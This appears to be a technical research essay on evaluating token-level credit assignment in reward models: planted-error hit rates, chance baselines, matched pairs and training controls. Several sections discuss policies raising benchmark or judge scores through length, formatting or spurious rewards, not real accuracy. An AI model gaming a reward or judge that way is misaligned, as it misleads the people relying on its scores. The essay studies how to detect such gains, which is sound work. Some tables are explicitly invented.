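These results don't contradict the edited summaries, because Rafailov and colleagues asked where the reward changes inside a text, while Razin and colleagues asked which of two whole texts scores higher. Sensitivity to particular tokens could even help locate an error within a text. A model that has learned to give "1987" a low probability in answers about the Berlin Wall will mark that token, but it may miss the same mistake when it is worded as "two years before the end of the decade's last summer". A model could also rank a reworded pair correctly because the closing hedges differ, without penalising the wrong date.

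Measuring how often the lowest token reward falls on a planted error, before and after rewording, would test whether the rewards track the false claim or just familiar words. The rewordings should express the same false claim in different tokens, and the test should include true but surprising details as a control. It would compare an implicit and an explicit reward model trained on the same preference pairs, with the explicit model's score divided among tokens by a method such as prefix-score differences. If the implicit model's hit rate stays similar after rewording, its token rewards track the claim. If its hit rate falls to that of a randomly chosen token while the explicit model's stays similar, the implicit rewards were responding to familiar words.

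## Testing whether token rewards find the error

The test proposed above for implicit and explicit reward models works for any kind of token reward. It takes responses with errors at known positions and measures how often the lowest token rewards fall on those errors. It requires no policy training, so the result doesn't depend on a benchmark score that may have risen for other reasons.

Scores after training are a poor test of whether token rewards find the error. In *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift*, Huang, Carvalho and colleagues (2026) trained models to tell correct tokens from false ones in summaries, then used the updated models to write new summaries. As a control, they assigned the labels at random, so the labels contained no information about where the errors were. Random labels did much worse than real ones with Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B,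 but Qwen3-8B trained on random labels still wrote summaries that scored higher for factual accuracy than the original model's.

### How to run the test

1. Collect responses, mark the wrong tokens, and include some responses without errors.
2. Choose the method's settings on other data, then compute the token rewards without access to the marks.
3. Convert the rewards into the quantity that the training algorithm applies to each token.
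4. Rank the tokens from lowest to highest and compare the ranking with the marks.

The third step matters for methods that put weights on a shared advantage. Training on a losing response pushes down the token with the largest weight the most, so the wrong token should have the largest weight in a losing response and the smallest in a winning one. With these methods, a poor result means that the policy learns the wrong things. With prefix-score differences and full, undiscounted returns, it mainly means slower training, because errors in the prefix scores cancel on average.

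The test needs a rule for how much text to mark as wrong. *BALTO* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that penalises claims a language model finds unsupported when it checks the response against a document. In the claim "total revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024", the method marks only "11.4%". If it can't isolate the wrong part, it marks the whole claim. Marking whole claims every time would make the test easier, because more tokens would count as hits.

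### Hit rates and chance

The hit rate in the top k is the share of responses with at least one wrong token among the k lowest-ranked tokens. It means little without the chance level. For a response of T tokens, m of them wrong, k random picks hit at least one error with probability

1 − C(T − m, k) / C(T, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 8 wrong tokens in 300, the results are:

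| Tokens picked | Chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 5 | 13% |
| 10 | 24% |
| 30 | 57% |

A hit rate of 30% in the top ten would therefore be barely better than guessing, while 30% in the top one would be a strong result. The chance level also varies between responses, so evaluators should calculate it for each response and then average the results. Ten tokens picked at random from 300 have a 3% chance of including an error if one token is wrong and a 66% chance if 30 are.

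Low rewards often come in runs, which complicates this. If the ten lowest rewards are next to each other, and so are the eight wrong tokens, a randomly placed block of ten overlaps the error in only 17 of 291 positions, or about 6% of the time. Sliding each response's own reward sequence along by a random distance gives a fairer estimate of chance because it keeps the runs intact.

The average difference in reward between wrong and correct tokens is not enough to show that the rewards find the error. The same problem appears with confidence scores. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) measures confidence in each token of a corrupted program, using three models that fill in many positions of a text at once. Dream-7B-Base had the largest average gap in confidence between correct and wrong tokens, at 0.578. Yet the token it was least confident in was an error in only 9.4% of cases,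 the lowest rate of the three.

Wrong tokens can have a much lower average reward than correct tokens even when the lowest rewards all fall on correct tokens. Suppose a 300-token response has 8 wrong tokens with rewards of −0.6, ten correct tokens with −1.0, and 282 correct tokens with zero. The wrong tokens average about 0.57 lower than the correct ones, but the ten tokens with the lowest rewards are all correct.

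### Precision, accuracy and sign

The hit rate only shows whether the picked tokens include at least one error, so the test also needs precision and recall. Precision is the share of picked tokens that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong tokens that are picked. If the ten tokens with the lowest rewards include 4 of the 8 errors, precision is 40% and recall is 50%. Repeating this for every list length gives a precision-recall curve. At any list length, random picks have an expected precision equal to the overall share of wrong tokens, here 2.7%.

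Accuracy, the share of all tokens classified correctly, is a poor measure of error detection when so few tokens are wrong. In a pilot study with Qwen3-8B on financial questions, Li and colleagues found that unsupported tokens made up 2.77% of a response on average, with a median of 1.87%, although 94.7% of groups of eight responses contained at least one response with an unsupported claim. At about the average rate, a response of 300 tokens has 8 errors. A detector that marks nothing in that response is 97.3% accurate, while one that marks 20 tokens, including all 8 errors, is only 96% accurate.

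*Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by scoring clean and faulty responses separately. It reports the share of tokens left unmarked for clean responses, and F1, which combines precision and recall, for faulty ones. On the MATH-500 mathematics problems, the small model Qwen3-0.6B scored 98.94 on clean responses and 9.86 on faulty ones. Training it as a detector lowered its score on clean responses to 94.83 but raised its score on faulty ones to 63.64.

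A ranking doesn't show whether training makes the wrong token less likely, so the last measure checks the sign of each token's final advantage. It reports the share of wrong tokens with a negative advantage and the share of correct tokens with a non-negative one. Methods with non-negative weights fail this check on every winning response because they can't turn a positive advantage negative. If the response's advantage is +1, a method that correctly gives "1987" a small weight still reinforces the year slightly.

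P2T has a similar limit, because the token rewards within a step all have the same sign as the step's score. If a process reward model gives +0.4 to a step with a wrong digit, that digit's reward is at least +0.4. Wu and colleagues' signed version doesn't fix this. With their setting of η = 0.5, the adjustment can remove at most half of the step's reward, so the digit still gets at least +0.2. BALTO does better on this test because it gives wrong tokens −1 and divides an equal positive total among the tokens of supported claims. With 8 wrong tokens and 160 supported ones, each supported token gets +0.05. The signs are right as long as the language model checks the claims correctly.

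### Planted errors in GSM8K solutions

The closest existing experiment to this test is in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025). Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from examples of good behaviour. In this experiment, a network called the critic learned to distinguish good solutions from bad ones, and each token's reward was the critic's log-odds for "good" at that token. One version of the critic scored every token, and another scored every fifteenth.

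To test it, Fanconi and colleagues took correct solutions to GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and made one change in each. They swapped an operator or altered a number, and kept the final answer. They then looked for the steepest drop in reward from one token to the next and counted a hit if it was within 1 or 7 tokens of the change. They call these measures Hit@1 and Hit@7, although the number here is a distance and not the length of a list. The table gives hit rates in per cent, with the chance levels implied by the reported gains in brackets:

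| Critic | Every token, within 1 | Every token, within 7 | Every 15 tokens, within 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.6 (11.4) | 54.9 (31.3) | 65.5 (52.3) |
| Llama3.1-8B | 65.8 (12.1) | 80.6 (33.1) | 86.1 (56.0) |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.0 (11.7) | 70.3 (31.8) | 78.9 (52.9) |

The abstract reports the 86.1% result, but guessing would have scored 56% on that measure. The 65.8% result is more impressive because it is almost 54 points above chance and requires locating the error almost exactly. All nine results are clearly above chance, so these rewards do respond to planted errors.

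However, the test used the kinds of error that the critic had trained on, such as flipped operators and slightly altered numbers, so the result doesn't show that it would find unfamiliar kinds. The test solutions were also short enough that a random guess would fall within the 15-token window about a third of the time. In a 300-token response, that would happen only about 5% of the time.

An error can become visible later than the token that was edited. If "12 − 4 = 8" becomes "12 + 4 = 8", the plus sign is the changed token, but "12 + 4" may look reasonable until the 8 appears. A critic that reads from left to right may lower its reward only at the 8. This would count as a miss if the drop must fall within 1 token of the edit, but a hit if it can fall within 7, so results for both distances are worth reporting.

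Fanconi and colleagues also show rewards for mistakes that a policy made on its own. In one solution, the reward stays positive through the valid steps and drops sharply at "12 - 2/3(12) = 4", which they identify as the first wrong step. The arithmetic is correct, so the mistake must be in applying this calculation to the question. Such a mistake would be harder to detect than an altered digit. But this evidence is qualitative and comes from chosen examples. The rewards also stay low after the drop, so a test that picked the lowest rewards instead of the steepest drop might select later tokens that only follow from the mistake.

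The critic's ability to find errors did not guarantee good training. With Qwen2.5-7B, the policy trained with a reward on every token solved 38.4% of GSM8K problems, while the one trained with a single reward at the end solved 85.8%. The algorithm averaged the token rewards and gave every token in a solution the same advantage, so it didn't use the rewards' positions. Fanconi and colleagues attribute the poor result to the critic's mistakes on individual tokens, which made the reward noisy.

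### Concentrated credit is not located credit

A method can give most of the credit to a few tokens without having found the error. *Self-Distillation Zero* (He, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) describes this concentration of credit as "token-level self-localization". In the paper's self-distillation method, SD-Zero, the teacher reads the policy's finished response and a phrase that depends on whether the answer was right.

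They sorted the tokens of each response by the size of the gap between teacher and policy, divided them into 20 equal groups, and averaged each group over 200 responses. A small share of the tokens accounted for most of the signal in wrong responses, while the signal in correct responses was spread much more evenly across tokens.

However, sorting removes the tokens' positions, so assigning the same values to random tokens would produce exactly the same chart. So would a signal concentrated on "Wait" and "Therefore", as in the self-distillation experiments described earlier. The teacher's prompt also differed between the two groups of responses. After a wrong answer, it included "Wait, this response is not correct, let me start over"; after a correct one, it included a phrase about rephrasing the solution. Those phrases may partly explain the difference in concentration.

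Only one example in this analysis shows where the signal falls. In a wrong solution to a geometry problem, the signal disfavours the tokens of a faulty symmetry argument and favours those of a valid coordinate approach. An error-locating signal should do this, but one case can't establish how often it happens. Marking the errors in the 200 responses and calculating a hit rate would answer that question.

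### Matched pairs

Planted errors alone don't show whether a formatting change would move the rewards just as much. For that, the test needs several versions of the same response: one with only the fact changed, one with only the formatting or hedge changed, and one with both changed. Take the true sentence about the fall of the Berlin Wall in November 1989. The factual edit changes the year to 1987, and the surface edit adds a bold header and the closing hedge. These invented rewards show the two patterns to look for:

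| Version | Error-locating: year | Error-locating: header and hedge | Surface-driven: year | Surface-driven: header and hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989, plain | +0.3 | none present | +0.1 | none present |
| 1987, plain | −0.5 | none present | +0.1 | none present |
| 1989, header and hedge | +0.3 | 0.0 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| 1987, header and hedge | −0.5 | 0.0 | +0.1 | +0.4 |

If the token rewards locate the error, the false year lowers its own reward by 0.8 whether or not the response has a header. If they follow surface features, changing the year has no effect, and the header and hedge get the largest rewards. The version with both changes can also show whether formatting reduces the penalty for the error, as it would if the false year lowered its reward by 0.8 in plain text but only 0.2 under a header.

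Raw token rewards can mislead when they are shares of a fixed total. If a header takes 40% of the attention, the other tokens' shares fall by 40% on average, even if the reward model treats the year as before. The year's rank among the words in its sentence is a better measure. The surface edits should also appear both before and after the factual claim, because a closing hedge can't affect an earlier token's reward if the method reads only from left to right.

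The surface edit must not change whether the response is right. If the prompt forbids commas, for example, a comma is the error. Hedges need a separate set of pairs, because a hedge such as "I am not certain of the year" is warranted in the 1987 version and less useful in the 1989 version.

The pairs also help show whether a failure comes from the reward model or the redistribution method. For each pair, the test records whether the sequence reward falls when only the fact changes. Suppose it falls in 120 of 200 pairs, and the lowest token reward is on the false fact in 84 of those 120 and in 8 of the other 80. The overall hit rate is 46%. But the reward model missed 40% of the errors, and the method located 70% of the errors that did lower the sequence reward.

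*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) gives an example in which token-level credit separates the error from the formatting. Its method runs the same response through the model under two prompts that differ only in the information behind one reward, such as a database error message. The tokens whose probabilities change most get most of the credit. In a database query with a wrong column name, "telefone", the error penalties fall mainly on that name and the selected columns, and the credit for correct formatting falls on the tags around the query. Matched pairs would show whether this holds across many queries.

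Matched edits can improve a reward model as well as test it. Fanconi and colleagues corrupted the reasoning in expert solutions but kept the style, so the critic couldn't use style to recognise the corrupted versions. They also grouped the policy's own solutions that reached the right answer with the expert ones. With both changes, the correlation between reward and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.54 with Qwen2.5-3B, and the correlation between reward and format fell from 0.28 to 0.11. But a critic trained on such edits will have an advantage in any test that uses them.

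### What to hold out

Four things should differ between the data used to build the token rewards and the data used to test them:

- **Error types.** A critic that trained on altered numbers should face swapped names, reversed causes and misapplied formulas.
- **Formats.** If the developers corrected a preference for lists and bold text, the test should include tables, headers and unfamiliar hedges.
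- **Domains.** Rewards tuned on mathematics may fail on history or finance. Huang and colleagues' summarisation study follows this principle by training on one dataset and testing on 11 others, although it measures the quality of new summaries and not the location of errors.
- **Annotators.** Otherwise a method can score well by copying one labeller's habits.

Min and colleagues labelled their training data with four language models and their test data with two others, GPT-5 and o3. Using different models for the test data is better than reusing the same ones, but two of the four training labellers and both test labellers come from OpenAI, so they may share blind spots. The training labellers also varied widely, with F1 scores from 44 to 71 against the test labels on MATH-500. GPT-5 and o3 scored 87 and 82 against the labels that combined their answers. Small differences between methods near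 those scores may therefore reflect the labels more than the methods.

### Baselines to beat

A method can beat chance without recognising errors. In the GSM8K experiment, every planted error was on a number or an operator. If 25 of a solution's 100 tokens are numbers or operators, a random pick among them finds the changed one 4% of the time, four times as often as a random pick among all tokens. Fanconi and colleagues compare their rewards with chance, but not with a simple rule like this. A method could also exploit position, since planted errors may be more common in the middle of a solution than in its opening sentence.

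Token rarity is the most important baseline. A small language model assigns a probability to each token, and the baseline selects the least probable ones. False details are often improbable, so a token reward that does no better than this baseline may be detecting improbable tokens rather than errors. The confidence results for Dream-7B-Base suggest that this baseline can be weak, at least in computer programs, but it is easy to include.

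The test also needs a baseline that picks punctuation and line breaks, because some methods give them a lot of credit. This baseline will sometimes find the real error, as with the forbidden comma. A stricter check would train a simple classifier on position, rarity and token type together, then measure whether adding the token reward helps it predict where the error is in new responses.

The sample must also be large enough to show a difference. With 200 responses, a measured hit rate of 40% has a 95% margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

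### Where the labels come from

For mathematics, step labels are the easiest error labels to find. ProcessBench, whose solutions Tiwari and colleagues altered in their rephrasing test, and PRMBench, another test set for process reward models, both mark errors by step. Testers can use these labels to check whether the lowest token reward falls in the wrong step, but not whether it falls on the wrong word. The rate expected by chance depends on the length of the wrong step. If that step has 60 of a solution's 300 tokens, a random token falls in it 20% of the time, however many steps the solution has.

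Some datasets mark spans or single words. FAVA, which Huang and colleagues used for their summaries, contains text with errors inserted at known positions, such as "October" in place of "November". These inserted errors may be easier to spot than a model's own mistakes. For their translation experiments, they used four language pairs from MLQE-PE, which labels the quality of individual words.

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, located errors in responses that models had produced themselves by looking for the earliest token at which a response left a correct path. Four language models each proposed a token, and people checked the cases in which at least two agreed. Agreement between the models, to within 3 tokens, was above 86% on all four benchmarks, and people approved more than 86% of the cases they checked. In one case, Qwen3-0.6B was calculating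 1.0175 to the power of 20 and wrote 0 instead of 1 after "1.4".

Tan and colleagues also required that replacing the wrong token with a better one put the response back on a correct path. This is stronger evidence than a label alone, because it shows that the token made a difference. It also removes many cases:

| Benchmark | Task | Failures | Failures with a clean pair of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
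| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | Acting as an agent | 300 | 17.0% |
| MATH | Mathematics | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | Programming | 270 | 19.6% |

Only about 21% of the failures passed. Some of the other 79% do have a single wrong token, but didn't pass because no replacement led to a correct answer or because the model's preference for the wrong token was too weak. Still, a test based on the cleanest cases covers only a small and probably easier part of the model's failures.

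### Errors with no single position

If a response leaves out a drug interaction or an exception to a rule, it contains no wrong token for a hit rate to count. Testers can still add the missing sentence and check whether the sequence reward rises. If it does, the reward model penalises the omission, although no token in the shorter response is an obvious place to assign that penalty. The number of such cases should be reported beside the hit rate, because excluding them without a count makes a method look more complete than it is. Min and colleagues, for example, discard training responses with a wrong final answer if none of their labellers finds a wrong token.

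Other errors are spread over a whole argument. Each sentence may be defensible, but the conclusion goes far beyond what they support together. Annotators could mark several acceptable positions, such as the conclusion and the sentence where the argument first goes too far, and the test could then compare average rewards by sentence. Tan and colleagues leave to future work failures that build up over several steps, and suggest moving from tokens to phrases or steps.

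Errors are also harder to label in long reasoning, because a false start is not always a mistake. He, Kaur and colleagues note that exploratory reasoning includes wrong turns and partial corrections that can be productive. If a solution gives "x = 3" and then finds the second root, the first statement may deserve no penalty. The labelling rule should specify in advance whether a corrected error counts as an error.

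### Repeating the test as the policy changes

A good result before training may not last, because training removes the errors that the rewards detect and leaves the others. Suppose a policy makes 100 errors in a sample of responses, and the token rewards find 80 of them. Training then eliminates 90% of those 80 and none of the other 20. A new sample of the same size has 8 detectable errors and 20 undetectable ones, so the hit rate falls from 80% to 29%, even though the method hasn't changed. The policy may also have learned to write more headers or hedges, which gives the method more wrong places to assign credit.

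The test should run on the policy's new outputs at several points in training, with fresh labels for its own mistakes and new planted errors in its current style. The original responses should stay in the test as a fixed comparison. If the hit rate falls on new outputs but not on the old ones, the policy has moved towards errors that the rewards miss. If it falls on both, the token rewards have become worse, which can happen if the method updates the reward model or the teacher during training.

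## Training comparisons that show why a benchmark score rose

A planted-error test can show whether token rewards fall on mistakes, but not why a policy trained with them scores higher on a benchmark. The policy may make fewer mistakes, or the judge may score its answers higher because they are longer. Telling these apart takes several training runs that each change one thing, and measurements that don't depend on the judge.

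### Rival explanations

Each explanation for a gain makes a prediction that a suitable control can test:

| Explanation | Prediction | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Denser rewards are less noisy | Uniform credit gains as much as the full method | One reward at the end; uniform credit |
| Uneven weights make the updates larger | Uniform credit with larger updates gains as much | Equal update size |
| The judge and the reward model both like length or formatting | Win rates rise, but the accuracy of claims doesn't | Credit only on surface tokens; a second reward model |
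| Answers become easier to extract | More responses have a readable answer, and those answers are no more accurate | A reward for format alone |
| The credit marks errors | Accuracy rises, and moving the credit to other tokens of the same type removes the gain | Credit only on content tokens; shuffling within token types |

Several of these can be true at once, so the controls should measure how much of the gain each one accounts for.

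The first explanation applies mainly to PPO. Plain GRPO already gives every token in a response the same credit, so it can serve as the uniform-credit control, and reweighting its advantage doesn't make the reward denser.

Gains from answer extraction are easy to overlook because they appear as higher accuracy, which looks like an objective measure. Measured accuracy is the share of responses with a readable answer, multiplied by the accuracy of those answers. If the readable share rises from 60% to 95% while 70% of readable answers are correct, accuracy rises from 42% to 66.5% even though the reasoning is no better. Evaluators should report both factors.

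A tool-calling experiment in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* shows how quickly token-level credit can change a model's format. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was trained with one reward for using the required format and another for calling the right tool. The paper's method, MRTPO, gave each reward mainly to the tokens relevant to it, while the control, GDPO, spread each reward evenly across tokens. After 10 training steps, the MRTPO policy produced the required format in 97% of test cases, compared with 2% for GDPO. By the end of training, their accuracies on one part of the benchmark were close, at 80.05% for MRTPO and 79.30% for GDPO. A test at step 10 would probably have shown a huge lead for MRTPO, mostly due to format.

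### Sparse, uniform and shuffled credit

The sparse control (a single reward at the end) and the uniform control should use the same prompts, reward model, drift penalty and number of sampled responses as the full method. Each version also needs its own learning-rate search, because a rate chosen for the full method favours that method. Any length penalty must apply to every version, as in Hu and colleagues' DATC experiments, where all methods lose reward for responses under 8 tokens or over 1,024.

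A score can also rise because a method uses more computation. Ma and colleagues' FACTOR method uses 3.5 times as many interactions with the environment as SERL, the method it builds on, and takes 1.25 times as long to train. To match that training time, they trained SERL for 188 steps instead of 150. The extra steps added 0.6 points on each of the three tasks, and FACTOR still led by 1.6 to 3.6 points.

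Evaluators should compare the full method with uniform credit as well as shuffled credit, because random weights did harm in the DATC and FACTOR experiments. MRTPO's results on database queries show the same effect. Average accuracy with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct was 73.15% for the full method, 71.55% for uniform credit and 71.03% for shuffled credit. The full method's 1.60-point lead over uniform credit is the better estimate of what placement added, because its 2.12-point lead over shuffled credit includes 0.52 points of harm from shuffling. Queries are marked right or wrong by running them, so a judge's preferences can't explain this gain.

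The timing of the shuffle also matters. MRTPO and DATC shuffle the finished weights, but Ma and colleagues scramble an action's tokens before the teacher scores them, which can change the weights themselves as well as their positions. A drop in success could then come from weights that are more or less concentrated than the originals.

PPO can safely drop past prefix-score differences, but shuffling may give an early token a reward that depends on later words, and dropping that reward biases the update. The original method doesn't have this bias, so if the shuffled run does worse, the bias may be responsible. For prefix-score methods, the sparse control is a fairer comparison because, with full, undiscounted returns, it has the same average update as the original method.

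Another way to test where credit is placed is to corrupt the information used to assign it. FACTOR's teacher receives feedback on what happened after an action, and Ma and colleagues replaced this with feedback from an unrelated episode. The average share of credit on an action's top token fell from 0.38 to 0.21, compared with 0.17 when the teacher had no feedback. So the concentration depends on feedback that matches the action, not just on extra text. They didn't report success rates for a policy trained with the unrelated feedback, which would show whether the concentration matters.

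Small differences between such runs may be noise. Ma and colleagues describe two of their SERL baselines as having the same settings, yet the average scores differ by 0.4 to 0.8 points. Unless the descriptions leave out a difference, this gap roughly indicates the noise in a three-seed average.

### Token type and token choice

An ordinary shuffle moves weight from one type of token to another, such as from numbers to punctuation, and also changes which number gets the most weight. If the gain disappears, either change could be the reason.

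Shuffling weights among tokens of the same type tests whether a method helps by finding the wrong token or just by emphasising that type. Suppose an answer about the Berlin Wall contains the years 1961, 1987 and 1990, with weights of 1, 4 and 1, and only 1987 is wrong. Shuffling the weights among the three years puts the 4 on a correct year two times out of three, but keeps the total weight on years the same. If a policy trained with the shuffled weights gets dates right as often as one trained with the original weights, the method helps by emphasising years, and finding the wrong one adds nothing.

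Researchers should settle the token types before training. A reasonable set is numbers, names, other content words, hedges and connectives, and formatting with punctuation. Words like "not" and "if" belong with the content words because they can change a claim. Doubtful cases such as "Wait" can go in either group, and running the control both ways shows whether the choice matters. The shuffle should also stay within the same quarter of the response, since a method may simply favour tokens near the end.

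Random weights can do harm, so it is useful to add a comparison that gives each token the average weight of its type in that response. This also keeps each type's total weight, but it weights tokens of the same type equally instead of randomly.

Two further runs test surface and content tokens directly. Suppose a response has 300 tokens, of which 60 are surface tokens with an average weight of 2.0 and 240 are content tokens with an average weight of 0.75:

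- Surface-only credit keeps the method's weights on the surface tokens and gives every content token 0.75.
- Content-only credit gives every surface token a weight of 1 and scales the content weights up by a third, so that they also average 1.

The overall average is 1 in both cases. Setting the unselected tokens to zero would be worse, because the policy would get no direct training on them and the comparison would exaggerate their importance.

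Giving credit only to surface features can be useful in itself, as giving extra weight to punctuation and line breaks was in the FlowTracer experiment. The control therefore has to measure accuracy as well as win rate.

### Equal update size

Weights that average 1 do not guarantee updates of equal size. DATC's weights range from 0.25 to 4. If a fifth of the tokens have a weight of 4 and the rest have 0.25, the average is exactly 1. But suppose the tokens' gradients are equally long and at right angles to one another. The combined gradient is then longer than under uniform credit by a factor of

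√(average of w²) = √(0.2 × 16 + 0.8 × 0.0625) ≈ 1.8

If the gradients all pointed the same way, the factor would be 1. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that FACTOR preserves the average weight of an action but not the length or direction of its gradient.

Shuffling the token weights can change the size of the updates, because some tokens have much longer gradients than others. For a choice between two candidates, the gradient with respect to the logits has length √2 × (1 − p), where p is the probability of the chosen token. This is 0.014 at p = 0.99 and 0.71 at p = 0.5, so a weight of 4 on the confident token moves the policy less than a weight of 0.25 on the uncertain one. If a method puts its large weights on uncertain tokens, shuffling makes the updates smaller, and the policy may improve more slowly for that reason alone. Shuffling among tokens of similar probability reduces this problem.

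The most direct control is to calculate the uniform-credit update on the same batch of responses, measure how far it moves the parameters, and rescale the full method's update to move them the same distance. Distance should be measured after gradient clipping and the optimiser, since both change the size of the update. This requires an extra backward pass at each step. An alternative that needs less compute is to compare policies at the same KL divergence from the starting model instead of at the same training step.

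One of Hu and colleagues' tests comes close to such a control. From the same starting point, they made one update with DATC and one with GRPO on each of 100 batches, and DATC had the higher estimated gain every time. Each update started from AdamW's initial optimiser state. If that state was empty, the first step would have moved almost every parameter by the same amount whatever the size of the gradient, so the two updates would have been nearly the same size. This makes larger steps a less likely explanation for DATC's advantage. But the estimated gain comes from the same approximate reward gradient that DATC uses to set its weights, and a single step is weak evidence of what happens over 250 steps.

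### Gains from random rewards

A policy can improve even when its reward contains no information about correctness. Shao and colleagues showed this in 2025 with Qwen2.5-Math models, which made large gains on mathematics benchmarks after training with rewards that were random, depended only on format, or even favoured wrong answers (recounted in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, 2026).

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, reports that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, almost three quarters of the 29.1-point gain from correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. The gains also largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer test.

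This is surprising because updates from a reward that has nothing to do with the response should average out to zero. The review describes three competing explanations:

- Clipping, the limit on how far one update can move a token's probability, may favour what the model already tends to do. With a limit of 20%, a token at 10% can rise only to 12% before its push stops. A token at 90% would have to pass 108% to reach the limit, so it never does. In Qwen's case, this could strengthen an existing habit of reasoning in the style of computer code.
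- The model may have seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.60% of the problems, compared with 3.80% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains.
- The strength of the starting model may be what counts. On this account, the bias from clipping is too small to matter, and gains also appear with some models outside the Qwen family.

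*Spurious Rewards Paradox* favours a version of the second explanation, in which training activates memorised answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues instead that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change the policy's entropy (how evenly it spreads probability over possible tokens). It also argues that its training questions don't overlap with the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math, but that doesn't settle whether the model had seen the test questions.

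The effect of random-reward training depends on both the starting model and the prompt. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two starting models changed by different amounts when trained on identical responses with random rewards. Random-reward training on meaningless strings of tokens also had sharply different results depending on whether an instruction to solve a maths problem came before the string. This happened in OLMo-2, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, so sensitivity to the prompt is not limited to Qwen.

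For token credit, the matching control keeps the method's token weights but replaces each response's score with a coin toss. Any improvement the policy still shows doesn't depend on the reward. The control should include a model family in which random rewards have failed to improve performance, and a benchmark newer than the model.

DATC and FACTOR improved policies from more than one model family. DATC raised AlpacaEval win rates over GRPO by 2.85 and 5.47 points with two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, and FACTOR beat SERL by 1.9 to 2.9 points with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's base family. But DATC, FACTOR and MRTPO ran their shuffled controls only on Qwen models. We therefore don't know whether random weights would hurt a Llama model as much, or whether placement would help it as much.

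### Controlled win rates

AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate uses a statistical model of the judge's choices to estimate how often the policy would win if its responses were as long as the reference responses. Arena-Hard's style control makes a similar adjustment for length and for formatting such as headers, lists and bold text.

These adjustments can change which of two methods ranks higher. In the attention-weighted DPO runs, one Llama model beat plain DPO on the raw AlpacaEval win rate but not on the length-controlled one.

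Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, give a more detailed example. (This is a different group from the one that introduced OPSD.) They trained Qwen2.5-7B with DPO on preference labels from four reward models. One was an ordinary model, one subtracted a fixed penalty per token, and one, ODIN, scored length and quality separately. Their own, FiMi-RM, learns how the bias varies with length and then removes it. GPT-4 compared the results with responses from the model before DPO:

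| Reward model | Raw win rate (%) | Length-controlled (%) | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 61.73 | 58.56 | 1,089 |
| Fixed length penalty | 62.89 | 57.67 | 980 |
| ODIN | 63.16 | 58.91 | 1,044 |
| FiMi-RM | 67.32 | 62.17 | 757 |

The fixed penalty scores 1.2 points higher than the ordinary model on the raw rate and 0.9 points lower on the controlled rate. Both differences are small, and the paper doesn't report how much results vary across runs. FiMi-RM scores highest on both rates, and its responses are 30% shorter than the ordinary model's, so extra length can't explain its lead.

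Length control lowered FiMi-RM's win rate by 5.2 points and the ordinary model's by only 3.2, although FiMi-RM's responses were the shortest. The size of the correction evidently doesn't follow average length, so word counts should appear beside the controlled rate.

Controlled rates can also correct too much or too little. Adjusting for length may remove deserved credit when the extra words contain true and useful facts. If the policy has learned to add hedges, adjusting for headers and lists will miss most of the effect.

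### A second reward model

Scoring responses with a reward model not used in training can show whether the policy has learned only what the training reward model favours. Hu and colleagues scored responses to 256 new prompts, but used the training reward model. The new prompts show that the gain extends beyond the training prompts, but the scores still contain that model's biases.

The second model should have different biases, and overall accuracy can't establish that. Zhao and colleagues tested reward models on human preference pairs and separated the pairs by which response was longer. The results for models built on Gemma2-9B were:

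| Reward model | All pairs (%) | People chose the longer response (%) | People chose the shorter response (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.42 | 80.86 | 47.63 |
| FiMi-RM | 67.34 | 69.07 | 66.38 |

FiMi-RM and the ordinary reward model have overall scores within a point of each other. But when people preferred the shorter response, the ordinary model was right slightly less than half the time, while FiMi-RM was right about two thirds of the time. The same check works for headers, bold text and hedges, using pairs in which only one response has the feature.

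### Measuring claims and style

For factual questions, the main outcome should be the accuracy of individual claims. Annotators can split each response into claims and check them against a source without knowing which training run produced the response. Removing headers and bold text first makes layout less likely to influence their judgments.

Evaluators should report the numbers of correct and wrong claims as well as the share that are correct. A policy that goes from 8 correct and 2 wrong claims per response to 4 correct and 1 wrong still has an accuracy of 80%, but gives the reader half as much information. If it drops to 4 correct claims and none wrong, its accuracy rises to 100%, but its responses may still be less useful. Evaluators also need a rule for hedged claims, such as counting "probably in 1987" as wrong if the year is wrong, but recording the hedge.

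Style counts should include headers, hedges and words per response. Headers and hedges per 100 words are also useful, because a response that is 50% longer will have 50% more hedges even if the rate of hedging hasn't changed. None of these counts requires another training run.

### An invented set of results

The following numbers are invented. The method reweights GRPO's advantage, so uniform credit is plain GRPO and there is no separate sparse run. Win rates are against a fixed set of reference responses, and the last three columns are averages per response. Assume that differences of 2 percentage points or more are real:

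| Version (invented results) | Raw win rate (%) | Controlled win rate (%) | Correct claims (%) | Second reward model | Headers | Hedges | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30 | 30 | 78 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 250 |
| Uniform credit | 40 | 38 | 82 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 280 |
| Uniform credit, larger updates | 42 | 39 | 82 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 290 |
| Full method | 50 | 43 | 86 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 360 |
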